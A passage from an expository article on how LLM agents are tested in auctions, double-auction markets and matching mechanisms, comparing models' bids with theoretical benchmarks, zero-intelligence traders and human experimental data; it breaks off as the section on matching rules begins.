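# Testing AI agents in auctions, matching mechanisms, markets and supply-chain games

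## What it means to test an AI agent in a market or mechanism

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an LLM that receives a goal and some information in words and returns an action. In economic settings, the action is a bid, a price, a ranking or an order for stock. Researchers now place LLM agents in auctions, matching schemes, trading markets and simulated supply chains. They specify the rules exactly, work out the best result in advance, and measure what the agents do.

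Such measurements are useful in practice because people already give LLMs jobs that include negotiating, pricing, bidding and financial work, as *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) notes. Social scientists have also started to use the models as cheap substitutes for human subjects.

Economists ran market experiments with people long before AI models existed. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and haggle, and found that prices were volatile and traders achieved only a fraction of the possible gains from trade. Vernon Smith repeated the experiment in 1962 with public bids, asks and trades, and prices soon settled near the level that balances supply and demand. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, still count this among the most important results in experimental economics. In seminars at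 Purdue University between 1964 and 1967, Smith developed a theory of what such experiments can establish, which he published in *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976). He received a Nobel prize in 2002.

### Environment, institution and behaviour

*Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics*, Smith's Nobel lecture (Smith, 2002), divides any market experiment into its environment, its institution and the behaviour of the people in it. The environment is the values that participants place on things, which determine how much there is to gain from trade. The institution is the messages that participants may send and the rules that turn those messages into contracts. Behaviour is the messages they choose, given the environment and the institution. In a sealed-bid house sale, for instance, the environment is what the house is worth to each bidder, the institution is the rule that the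 highest bidder wins and pays their bid, and the behaviour is the number that each bidder writes down. Economists call an institution a mechanism when it is stated as a precise rule that maps messages to outcomes.

Outside the laboratory, an economist can see the rules and the bids but not the values, meaning what the item is worth to each bidder. A bid of $300,000 could come from someone who would have paid $340,000 or from someone who bid the most they would pay, and the economist can't tell which from the record. If an experimenter sets the values and the rules, only behaviour is left to vary, so the experimenter can measure it.

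Smith set buyers' values in the laboratory by paying them for what they bought. A buyer receives a card saying that one unit of an unnamed good is worth $8. The good does not exist, but the experimenter will redeem it for $8, so a buyer who gets it for $5 takes home $3. A value set this way is called an induced value. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, gives the general argument. Suppose the experimenter pays R(q) for q units that cost p each. The buyer ends up with R(q) − pq and gets some unknown satisfaction U from that sum. As long as more money is better than less, U is largest where R(q) − pq is largest, which is where R′(q) = p, meaning that the payment for one more unit equals its price. The experimenter can therefore set the buyer's demand by choosing R, without knowing U. Smith points out that induced values are not artificial,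 since shares, bonds and banknotes also have value only because of what the holder may claim with them.

The argument depends on several conditions listed in *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026), a set of course slides. Participants must want more of the reward, and the reward must depend on their actions in a way they understand. It must also be large enough to outweigh boredom and effort, and each participant must know only their own payoff. Applying the findings outside the laboratory requires the further assumption that the same regularities hold there.

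Some of this is easier with LLM agents. Privacy, for example, is simple to arrange, because a program can put each agent's value into a separate prompt (the text that the model receives). But the incentive is different, because an LLM agent earns no money. Its prompt tells it to maximise profit, and the experimenter relies on the model to act accordingly. In 1980, Smith considered experiments in which human subjects only pretended that profits were real. He thought such role-playing could be informative, but that its results were more likely to vary with the experimenter, the group of subjects and the complexity of the task. Results from language models may vary in the same way.

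### One test from prompt to score

The market that Struski and colleagues modeled on Smith's 1962 design illustrates the whole procedure. It is a double auction, in which eleven buyers post bids and eleven sellers post asks at the same time. Each buyer has a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, and both range from $0.75 to $3.25 in 25-cent steps. The agents are not told the competitive equilibrium, which is the price and quantity at which supply equals demand when no trader can set the price. In this market, it is six trades at $2.00.

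A program then picks, at random, an agent that has not yet traded in the current round. The prompt gives the agent its limit price, the best bid and best ask, the history of all offers and of its own actions, and an instruction to maximise profit. It does not specify how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. The agent answers with a price. If a buyer's bid reaches the best ask, the program executes a trade at the ask and both parties leave the round. If the bid beats the best bid but falls short of the ask, it becomes the new best bid. Otherwise the program rejects it. A buyer's profit is the limit price minus the price paid, and a seller's is the price received minus the limit price. The rules allow agents to trade at a loss. A round lasts up to 300 turns, and a run has five rounds.

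The test works only if a program can process the agent's reply, which isn't guaranteed. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues got no usable bids from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in auctions where the price rises on a clock, although the same model bid normally in sealed-bid formats.

Struski and colleagues ran the market ten times for each of three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro), each time with a new random seed, the number that starts the program's random draws. Repetition matters because the order of turns is random and the models' answers are partly random. The sample size also depends more on the number of runs than on the number of bids. Agents in one market react to each other's offers, so a run with hundreds of bids is closer to one observation than to hundreds.

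The most common score in this literature is allocative efficiency, which is the gains from trade that participants realised as a share of the largest gains possible. In this market the maximum is $7.50, reached when the five buyers with the highest limits buy from the five sellers with the lowest. (The sixth trade, between a buyer and a seller who both have a limit of $2.00, adds nothing.) Suppose a buyer with a limit of $1.50 buys early from a seller with a low limit, and the buyer with a limit of $2.25 then buys nothing. Both parties to the early trade gain, but the total falls by 75 cents to $6.75, so efficiency is 90 percent. Struski and colleagues also measure how far prices stray from $2.00, because a market can allocate goods well at erratic prices.

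### What theory says a participant should do

Efficiency describes the whole market. Judging a single bid requires knowing what a good bid would have been, which is easy in some mechanisms. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a painting at $10. Bidding $12 instead of $10 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $10 and $12, and then the bidder pays more than the painting is worth to them. Bidding $8 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $8 and $10, and then the bidder loses a painting they could have bought for less than $10. So no other bid ever does better than $10. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

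A first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid, lacks this property. Bidding your full value guarantees zero profit. How far below it you should bid depends on how the others bid, so the theoretical benchmark is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing only their own. Suppose two bidders have values drawn evenly from 0 to 100 and your rival always bids half of their value. A bid of b (up to 50) then wins with probability 2b/100, and your expected profit is (v − b) × 2b/100, where v is your value. This profit is largest at b = v/2, so you should also bid half of your value. The same reasoning applies to your rival, so both bidding half is an equilibrium. For n bidders the fraction becomes (n − 1)/n, the benchmark that Shah and colleagues use. They divide the average distance between actual and benchmark bids by the average benchmark bid,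 which puts deviations in different auction formats on one scale.

### Theory, people and scripts as yardsticks

Theory is the most precise benchmark available, but people regularly fail to meet it. Researchers therefore also need a human benchmark, the results of people in the same or a closely similar experiment, to see whether an agent's error is peculiar to the machine. Good human benchmarks are hard to find. Published auction experiments seldom include the individual bids, so Shah and colleagues reconstructed plausible human bids from the averages and percentages in old papers, and they use the reconstruction only for rankings and directions. Struski and colleagues can compare their prices and trade counts with those of Smith's traders, but their table has no efficiency figure for the human market. Their conclusion that LLM markets allocate goods less efficiently than human ones therefore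 rests on the price and volume comparison and on the wider experimental record.

The remaining yardstick is a scripted baseline, a simple fixed rule that plays the agent's role. Comparing the agent with this baseline separates the agent's effect on the results from the effect of the setting. Ladley (2012) explains in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that if a model reproduces the market's rules accurately and its traders act at random, any regularity that fails to appear cannot come from the rules alone.

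*The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) recounts the classic case, which began in a course on program trading that Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University. Twelve people, mostly MBA students, traded in a double auction, and prices quickly settled in the low eighties, where theory put the equilibrium ($82–86). The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder for one to compete against. He and Dan Gode wrote a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory, did not learn and did not try to do well. A market of twelve copies reached an efficiency of around 99 percent, virtually the same as the students, and Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug in the program.

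Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, concluded that the efficiency of a double auction derives largely from its structure. A buyer with a value of $180 draws random bids from a much wider range than one with a value of $60, so most high bids come from buyers who value the good highly. Likewise, most low asks come from sellers with low costs. The rules match high bids with low asks, and offers continue until few profitable trades remain. Sunder also describes a simplified version that can be solved on paper, with one profitable buyer-seller pair and an unlimited number of traders who should not trade. Even there, expected efficiency does not fall below about 80 percent.

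Researchers dispute how much of this is due to the institution. Gode and Sunder called the ban on loss-making offers a budget constraint, and so part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that no real market could enforce it. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more cash than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because that value is private. They therefore argue that refusing a losing trade is a minimal form of rationality on the trader's part. They also deny that the random traders' prices converge. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people and 1.74 with a program that used a simple learning rule.

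The critics seem right on both points, and their corrections make the result more useful. Ladley reports that without the ban on losses, random traders reached only about 90 percent efficiency. So in markets like these, the rules give about 90 percent efficiency even with purely random traders, adding a ban on losses raises it to about 99 percent, and steady prices require some learning. An LLM market with 90 percent efficiency may therefore be doing no better than random traders would under the same supply and demand. Because the exact figures depend on supply and demand, the random-trader baseline has to be run under the same conditions as the LLM market, not borrowed from another paper.

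### What the test is for

Which yardstick counts depends on why anyone is running the test, and much confusion comes from mixing the purposes up.

One purpose is to judge the agent as a delegate, someone who acts on another person's behalf. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) uses "agent" in this older economic sense, in which one party decides for another, the principal. The principal wants a good result and doesn't care whether the agent bids like a human. Theory provides a natural benchmark, but an equilibrium strategy is best only if the others play theirs. Against a rival who always bids 10, a first-price bidder with a value of 80 should bid 11, and an agent that bids the textbook 40 pays 29 more than it needs to. The fair comparison is therefore with the best reply to the agent's actual opponents. This problem disappears in a strategy-proof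 mechanism, which is one reason these mechanisms make clean tests.

A different use of an agent is to stand in for people. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) argue for this in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, which they first drafted using experiments on GPT-3 and have since updated by rerunning them on newer models. Economists have long reasoned with *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person to whom they give preferences and information to explore how that person would behave in a scenario. Horton and colleagues propose using LLMs in the same way, under the name *Homo silicus*. They argue that LLMs contain an implicit model of human behaviour because they have learned from so much writing about buying, bargaining and job-hunting, and that a researcher can explore this model by simulation in minutes and for very little money. They see this as closer to theorising than to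 gathering data, and want experiments with real people to confirm the results.

An agent that stands in for people should be judged by how closely it matches human behavior, so playing better than people do is a defect. In the sealed-bid auctions with private values that Shah and colleagues ran, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at equilibrium, which left them hardly any errors to compare with human ones. They conclude that matching theory and matching people are separate criteria. Hoshino and colleagues found that LLM agents reported their preferences truthfully far more often than human subjects do in comparable matching experiments. This truthfulness is useful in a delegate, but it means the agents may mispredict how parents will fill in a school application.

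Researchers may also want to know whether an institution still works when its participants are AI agents. Double auctions and matching mechanisms earned their reputation with human participants, and they may not work as well with agents. Struski and colleagues say a model has "market-institution alignment" if markets filled with agents built on it deliver what the institution delivers for people. The score should then measure the outcome, such as efficiency or the stability of a matching, with individual bids used only to explain it. Random traders can produce an excellent outcome, and skilled traders can spoil one by holding out for a better price until time runs out. All three yardsticks have some bearing here, but it is the scripted baseline, which researchers most easily leave out, that shows whether the agents improved the outcome or made it worse.

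### What every such test assumes

Smith (2002) argues in *Method in Experiment* that laboratory experiments make it possible to compare mechanisms because the experimenter knows the best allocation and the participants do not, whereas in the field nobody knows it. He was answering a prominent theorist who asked why the experimenter doesn't simply impose that allocation. Smith also points out that every experiment tests a prediction together with auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instructions were clear and the payoffs adequate. When a prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be at fault.

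Testing an LLM agent also involves assuming that the agent adopts the payoff it is given. Horton and colleagues found encouraging evidence for this assumption when they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek simple choices about dividing money, such as "400 for the other player and 600 for you, or 700 and 300". Without further instruction, the models differed from people and from one another. Llama tended to choose selfishly, while the other three tended to choose the largest total. When the prompt said that the agent cared only about its own payoff, only about the total, or only about fairness, the models followed the instruction almost perfectly, although in a few cases DeepSeek and Llama did not pick the fair option. This is the best argument for inducing values in a language model. If the prompt doesn't specify a goal, the test measures the model's default preferences,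 which vary by developer.

Horton and colleagues then combined the agents that followed their instructions to simulate people more accurately. They chose the mixture that best matched human choices in these games, which for GPT-4o was 53 percent selfish, 10 percent fair and 37 percent total-maximising agents. On two-stage games not used in the fitting, the mean squared error against human choices was 0.094, about half the 0.182 for the same models without instructions.

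Markets are harder to understand than choices about dividing money, so the tester must also assume that the agent has grasped the rules. Suppose that an agent bids $8 in a second-price auction for a painting worth $10 to it. It may have missed that truthful bidding is safe, misread the rules as those of a first-price auction, or acted on a general caution learned in training. The score is the same in each case, so researchers need further conditions, such as comprehension questions or a second wording of the same rules, to tell these explanations apart.

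Finally, the agent should not be reciting a known answer. Smith's experiments, auction theory and decades of commentary on both are very likely in the training data. How much this matters again depends on the purpose. A delegate that bids truthfully because textbooks recommend it still serves its principal, at least as long as the rules match those in the textbooks. But if the agent is a stand-in for people, a remembered result is no evidence of how people would behave in a new situation.

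Horton and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was reciting a memorised answer to a famous survey question, in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. They gave GPT-4 agents various political views and asked how fair the increase was. They then translated the question into ten languages, rewrote it with other goods and occasions, and had GPT-4 write ten versions meant to disrupt the pattern. Agents with right-wing views generally still found the increase fairer than agents with left-wing views did, though the translations made some differences between intermediate views less clear. This rules out a memorised answer about snow shovels, but the model may still have absorbed a cliché about politics and prices, which would produce the same pattern however the question was worded.

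An auction allows a stricter check. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) had GPT-4 agents with assigned limit prices bid for a piece of art in an open ascending auction. The final price was close to the second-highest limit, as theory predicts. But when they described the same auctions to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the final prices, its answers were very inaccurate. So the realistic prices did not come from a result the model could recall and state. A newer model might well predict the prices correctly too, but the design still works because the experimenter can draw new values for every run. Even if an agent knows from its training that bidders should drop out at their limit, it still has to apply that rule to numbers it has never seen.

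## Auctions and how agents' bids compare with theory and with people

Unlike a double auction, a one-sided auction has no competition among sellers, and each buyer decides only how much to bid. Theory gives the best bid for each standard format, and decades of laboratory experiments show how people's bids differ from it.

### The formats and their best bids

In a sealed-bid auction, every bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Governments award contracts and mining leases through first-price auctions, and search engines sell advertising space through second-price ones, according to *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics.

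In a second-price auction, your bid determines whether you win but not what you pay. Suppose the prize is worth $30 to you. The table shows what you would earn with each of three bids if your two rivals bid $20 and $26, and if they bid $20 and $33.

| Your bid | Rivals bid $20 and $26 | Rivals bid $20 and $33 |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | You lose the auction: $0 | You lose the auction: $0 |
| $30 | You win and pay $26: +$4 | You lose the auction: $0 |
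| $35 | You win and pay $26: +$4 | You win and pay $33: −$3 |

The $30 bid earns at least as much as the others in both columns. But $35 earns the same in the first column, so a bidder can overbid for a long time before losing any money.

The first-price equilibrium in which two bidders each bid half their value extends to any number of bidders, n. Suppose values are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and each of your n − 1 rivals bids (n − 1)/n of their value. If you bid b, your chance of beating one rival is proportional to b, and your chance of beating all of them is proportional to b^(n−1). If your value is v, your expected profit is proportional to (v − b) × b^(n−1). This is largest when (n − 1)(v − b) = b, which gives b = v(n − 1)/n. If your value is $30, the equilibrium bid is $20 against two rivals and $27 against nine. The formula assumes that bidders care only about average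 profit. Someone who dislikes risk bids more to improve the chance of winning.

The seller earns the same on average from first-price and second-price auctions. If the highest of three values is $30, each of the other two is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $30, and the larger of them averages $20. The winner of a second-price auction pays that $20 on average, which is also the winner's equilibrium bid in a first-price auction.

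In an ascending-clock auction, the price rises in small steps, and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. A bidder's best strategy is to stay until the price reaches what the item is worth to them, so in theory the result is the same as in a second-price sealed-bid auction. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that people in laboratory experiments find this strategy more easily with a rising price than with a sealed bid.

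All of this assumes private values, where each bidder knows what the prize is worth to them and would learn nothing more about that from the other bidders. Private values can still be correlated, and economists then call them affiliated. In a common-value auction, the prize is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. Suppose three companies bid for an oil tract worth $100 million, and their geologists estimate it at $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. The estimates are right on average, but if each company bids its own estimate, the most optimistic one wins and, under first-price rules, loses $20 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. To avoid it, a bidder has to reduce its estimate to what the tract is likely to be worth if every rival's estimate is lower, and the more rivals there are, the larger the reduction.

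### Five models in seven formats

Shah and colleagues tested three large models that answer without extended reasoning: GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025). For comparison they added GPT-5-mini (August 2025), which reasons at length before answering, and Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Each auction had three bidders, all running on the same model. Every bidder received a value and an instruction to maximise expected profit, and had no experience of earlier auctions. Private values ranged from $0 to $49.

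They measure error as the scaled mean absolute deviation, or SMAD:

SMAD = 100 × (average of |b − b*|) / (average of b*)

Here b is the actual bid and b* is the benchmark, which is the bidder's value in second-price and clock auctions and the equilibrium bid in first-price auctions. For example, if three bidders in a first-price auction have values of $12, $30 and $42, their benchmark bids are two-thirds of those values, or $8, $20 and $28. If they bid $10, $24 and $27, they are off by $2, $4 and $1. The SMAD is the total deviation of $7 divided by the total benchmark of $56, or 12.5 percent.

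Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human bids by fitting a model to each paper's published figures. In the model, a person bids near, above or below the benchmark, with a separate probability for each. In the second-price auctions of Shengwu Li's 2017 experiment, for example, about 50 percent of bids were truthful and 40 percent were overbids. Shah and colleagues treated the remaining 10 percent as underbids and set the size of the overbids so that the average bid was 1.08 times value. They then generated artificial bids from the fitted model and computed the SMAD from them.

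The results below are in percent. In "open" clock auctions, but not "closed" ones, bidders are told when a rival leaves. A dash marks cells with eight or fewer usable bids. The common-value rows use a benchmark based on profit, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
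| First-price, private | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, affiliated | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Closed clock, affiliated | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, private | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Open clock, affiliated | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

### The size of the errors

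Shah and colleagues compare models with people on the size of errors, their direction and the ordering of formats by difficulty. The sizes mostly do not match. To account for uncertainty in the human figures, the researchers re-drew the fitted parameters 2,000 times and computed a 95 percent band for each of the five private-value formats. GPT-4o's error falls inside the band in one format, Claude's and Gemini's in two each, and GPT-5-mini's and Llama's in none.

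Even the close matches are partly accidental. In private-value first-price auctions, Claude and the reconstructed human bidders had similar errors relative to the equilibrium bid, 24.1 and 24.8 percent, but they bid differently. The human auctions had five bidders and Claude's had three. With five bidders, the equilibrium bid is 80 percent of value, so someone who bids their full value is 25 percent too high, which is close to the human error. With three, the equilibrium bid is 67 percent of value, and since nearly all of Claude's errors were overbids, its score means it bid about 83 percent of its value.

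The human first-price deviation of 24.8 percent is also questionable. It comes from an experiment in Kagel and Levin (1993), *Independent Private Value Auctions*, in which groups of five or ten students bid real money. Shah and colleagues arrive at this figure by treating the human bids as essentially equal to full value. But in Kagel and Levin's data, 92 percent of first-price bids in groups of five were more than five cents below value. If people typically bid well below value, the true deviation is smaller than 24.8 percent. It would still be larger than the second-price deviation as long as it exceeded 5.6 percent, but the reported 4.4-fold gap is unreliable.

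### The direction of the errors

In first-price auctions with private values, people and the three large non-reasoning models all tend to bid above equilibrium. In second-price auctions, people and models tend to err in different directions. Kagel and Levin found that with five bidders, 67 percent of people's bids were above value, 27 percent were at value and 6 percent were below, so about 92 percent of the bids that missed value were too high. Among bids more than 2 percent away from value, 81 percent of GPT-4o's, 94 percent of Llama's and all of Gemini's were too low. Only Claude mostly overbid, with two-thirds of its misses above value, and it switched to underbidding when values were affiliated. GPT-5-mini had only one bid outside the 2 percent margin.

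In the affiliated second-price auction, people and GPT-4o deviate from theory by similar amounts on average (9.3 and 10.7 percent), but usually in opposite directions. Of the human deviations, 80 percent are overbids, while 92 percent of GPT-4o's are underbids. A seller who used GPT-4o to forecast revenue would therefore expect to earn less than theory predicts, when human bidders would probably pay more.

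Kagel and Levin offer two reasons why people overbid. Bidders don't think to ask what they gain by bidding above value and winning, compared with bidding their value. Experience also seldom corrects them, because in groups of five the winner lost money only about a quarter of the time. Only 2 of their 21 second-price bidders ended a session with five or more consecutive bids exactly at value. GPT-4o did not improve with experience either. When Shah and colleagues ran 15 rounds and showed it all past bids, its average second-price deviation was 12.8 percent in the first five rounds and 14.5 percent in the last five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

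It is less clear why most of the models underbid. The prompt is one possible cause. Kagel and Levin point out that earlier experiments in which people seemed to learn truthful bidding had banned bids above value, which are the usual human error. The instructions in an earlier GPT-4o run by Shah and colleagues set a similar limit. GPT-4o still underbids with the current prompts, which have no such limit, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation.

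### The ordering of the formats

Shah and colleagues think the third comparison is the one a designer can use. Someone choosing between two auction formats may only need to know which one bidders will find harder. The measure is Kendall's tau, which checks whether people and the model rank each pair of formats the same way. It equals the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. Five private-value formats make ten pairs. GPT-4o agrees with people on eight and disagrees on two, so its tau is 0.60. Both disagreements involve the closed clock, where the human figure is especially uncertain.

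Claude and Gemini score 0.67 on the four formats where they have enough bids. GPT-5-mini scores −0.33 on three formats, but its errors are so small that their ranking is arbitrary. Llama scores −1.00 on the same three, the exact reverse of the human order.

The coefficient, 0.60, stayed positive in all 2,000 re-drawings of the model's bids and the human parameters, so the measured ranking is fairly stable. A score that high could still arise by chance, since 14 of the 120 possible orderings of five formats, or about 12 percent, would score 0.60 or more. The agreement of three models is more persuasive than one score, though models that learned from similar text are not independent tests.

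The individual contrasts are more informative than the overall coefficient, though some are more informative than others. All three large non-reasoning models did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. But a script that always bids its full value would make no errors in a second-price auction and, with three bidders, would bid 50 percent too high in a first-price one. A bidder can therefore reproduce this ordering without human-like reasoning, simply by bidding near its value.

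GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7 percent with sealed second-price bids to 0.8 percent with the open clock. This improvement is harder to attribute to the benchmark, which is the same in both auctions. A script that always stopped at 90 percent of its value would have an error of about 10 percent in either one. With the clock, GPT-4o only had to compare the price with its value at each step, and it nearly always did this correctly.

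A clock auction doesn't reveal how high the winner would have bid. A bidder who values the item at $20 but would have stayed in until $40 may win at $15, and the data won't show the mistake. The SMAD for clock auctions therefore covers only the bidders who dropped out, and it can miss overbidding. Missed overbids can't explain GPT-4o's improvement, because nearly all its sealed-bid errors were underbids, which a clock auction does reveal. They could explain part of the human improvement.

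The bigger problem is missing data. GPT-4o has 106 usable bids for the open clock and 114 for the closed one. Claude has 46 and 2, and Gemini has 2 and 46, so the data for each of those models support the clock result in only one version. Llama has 8 and 2. GPT-5-mini has none because it stated the right strategy at the outset instead of going through the steps. That answer might satisfy a person who sent it to bid, and an auction program that accepted a drop-out price in advance could have used it.

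### The winner's curse

Every model, including GPT-5-mini, made large errors in common-value auctions. Shah and colleagues also varied the number of bidders in auctions with GPT-4o. Under first-price rules, the winner lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven, and the share of winners who made a profit fell from 24 percent to zero. Under second-price rules, the winner gained an average of $1.30 with four bidders and lost $2.83 with seven. People also did worse with more bidders. In a 1986 experiment by Kagel and Levin, the average winner lost $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven.

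All five models deviated more under first-price than under second-price rules, as people do. This is the only ordering on which GPT-5-mini and Llama agree with the other three. It is also the least surprising, because a script that simply bids its estimate would also show a stronger winner's curse under first-price rules. In the oil example, companies that bid this way lose $20 million under first-price rules but break even under second-price rules, where the winner pays the middle estimate.

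The numbers used in the main comparison make the mistakes look worse, if anything. The prize was worth between $20 and $29, and each bidder received a signal within $20 of its value. Any signal between $9 and $40 is equally likely whatever the prize is worth, so it gives the bidder no information about the value. The prompt states the range of values, and a bidder who never offered more than $20 could not lose money. The test for the winner's curse therefore partly measures whether a model notices that its signal is nearly useless.

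### Accuracy and likeness to people

The benchmark shows why closeness to theory and similarity to people have to be judged separately. GPT-5-mini bids very well when values are private, but a designer relying on it would conclude that sealed second-price and first-price auctions are equally easy, which is false for people. Llama makes many mistakes, but they are unlike the ones people make. The size of GPT-4o's errors varies across auction formats much as it does for people, even when the errors are in the opposite direction. A simulation of people has to reproduce human errors, and an average distance from theory cannot show whether it does.

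Studies of other games have found similar results. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between LLM agents and people, includes an experiment on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. The better the agents reasoned, the closer their results were to the theoretical solution and the further from those of people.

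In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), people and LLM agents played the seller in second-price auctions and set a reserve price, the lowest price at which they would sell. The people's reserve prices averaged about 27, but some chose 0 and others 100. The agents' prices varied less and never went above 80, and overall the agents earned more. A researcher who used these agents to study how a population of sellers behaves would miss the extreme ones.

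Reasoning does not guarantee good bids, however. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small reasoning models menus of possible bids and limited the length of their reasoning. In 3,519 cases using eBay data, a model wrote down the value of the best option and ranked it first, but in 1,074 of those cases it then chose a different one, often the highest bid on the menu. GPT-5-mini's near-perfect play is therefore evidence only about that model in simple private-value auctions.

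The three models that preserved the human ordering all date from February 2025 or earlier and do not reason at length. If newer models play more like GPT-5-mini, developers may be retiring the models best suited to simulating people. Shah and colleagues recommend checking each model against known human orderings before using it to screen new designs, and then testing the designs that pass on people. Their GPT-4o experiments cost under $400, while a comparable human study would cost roughly $15,000.

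### Clock wording and closing times

Shah and colleagues also tried to use the ordering to predict how the models would bid. People bid more truthfully when a sealed-bid auction is described as a clock auction, so the researchers expected the same description to make the models bid more truthfully. They told the models to treat the sealed bid as an automatic exit price in a simulated clock auction, and left the rules unchanged.

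GPT-4o's SMAD fell from 11.8 to 6.2 percent, and its share of truthful bids, those within 2 percent of value, rose from 28 to 45 percent. Claude's SMAD fell only from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, and its share of truthful bids dropped from 28 to 7 percent because it switched from overbidding to slightly underbidding. Gemini got worse on both measures, with SMAD rising from 5.0 to 9.3 percent and truthful bids falling from 62 to 37 percent. Gemma-3-27B, an open model tested separately, improved on both.

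Shah and colleagues count this as a success for GPT-4o and Claude, and say Gemini was already too close to truthful for them to expect a gain. That would explain an unchanged score, but Gemini's error nearly doubled. If the human finding is that clock wording makes people more truthful, the natural measure is the share of truthful bids. Only GPT-4o improved on that measure, and the forecast did about as well as chance overall.

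Researchers also disagree about why clock auctions help people. In *Obviousness around the clock*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) separated the features of a clock auction and found significant effects from the feedback bidders received, but not from bidding step by step. They conclude that framing has surprisingly large potential. If so, a model may respond to the clock for reasons that have little to do with why people do. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests a wider range of descriptions and reasoning prompts on LLM bidders.

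The last test concerns when agents bid. On eBay, a bidder enters a maximum, and the site raises their bid only as far as needed to stay ahead. The auction ends at a fixed time (a hard close), and many bidders wait until the final moments so that rivals cannot respond. Early Amazon auctions had a soft close, in which a late bid extended the auction. Roth and Ockenfels, in *Last Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, found significantly more late bidding on eBay. The two sites also differed in other ways, but Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An Experimental Analysis of Ending Rules in Internet Auctions*, showed in controlled experiments that the closing rule alone can produce the difference.

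Shah and colleagues simulated hard-close and soft-close auctions with three GPT-4o bidders and ten scheduled bidding periods. In the last period, bidders acted at the same time and could not see each other's moves. Under the soft close, a last-period bid that changed the leader added another period. The eventual winner last raised its maximum bid in the tenth period in 19 of 30 hard-close auctions (63 percent) and 2 of 30 soft-close auctions (7 percent).

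The difference is large and in the same direction as in people, but of all the results, this one is the most open to suspicion of memorization. The prompt describes the sale as an eBay auction and says that bidders may bid "even on the final day", and last-minute bidding on eBay is a popular topic on the web. GPT-4o's late bids may come from reasoning that rivals will have no time to respond, or they may reproduce common advice about eBay. Running the same rules under an invented name, without the hint, would help distinguish these explanations.

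## Matching mechanisms and whether agents report their preferences truthfully

Auctions use money to decide who gets what, but public schools do not sell places, and many countries forbid selling kidneys. In such cases, participants submit rankings instead of bids, and a rule turns the rankings into a matching, which is a list of who is paired with whom. An agent has to decide whether to submit its real ranking or a different one.

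### Stability and efficiency

In a small example, three students apply to three schools, A, B and C, which have one seat each. Student 1 ranks the schools B, A, C. Students 2 and 3 both rank them A, B, C. Each school ranks the students in a priority order, which might reflect distance or siblings already enrolled. School A's order is 1, 3, 2 and school B's is 2, 1, 3. School C's order makes no difference, because C is everyone's last choice.

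A student and a school form a blocking pair if the student prefers that school to her own and has higher priority there than someone it admitted. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pairs and nobody would rather be unmatched. Stability matters to school authorities because a family that loses a seat to a child with lower priority has grounds for a legal challenge, as Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2024) point out in *School Choice with Consent*.

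A matching is efficient for the students if no other matching would give one of them a better school without giving another a worse one. This definition ignores the schools because it treats their priority orders as administrative rules rather than preferences. Efficiency here is a yes-or-no property, unlike allocative efficiency in a double auction, so researchers report the share of runs that end in an efficient matching.

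### Five rules and one example

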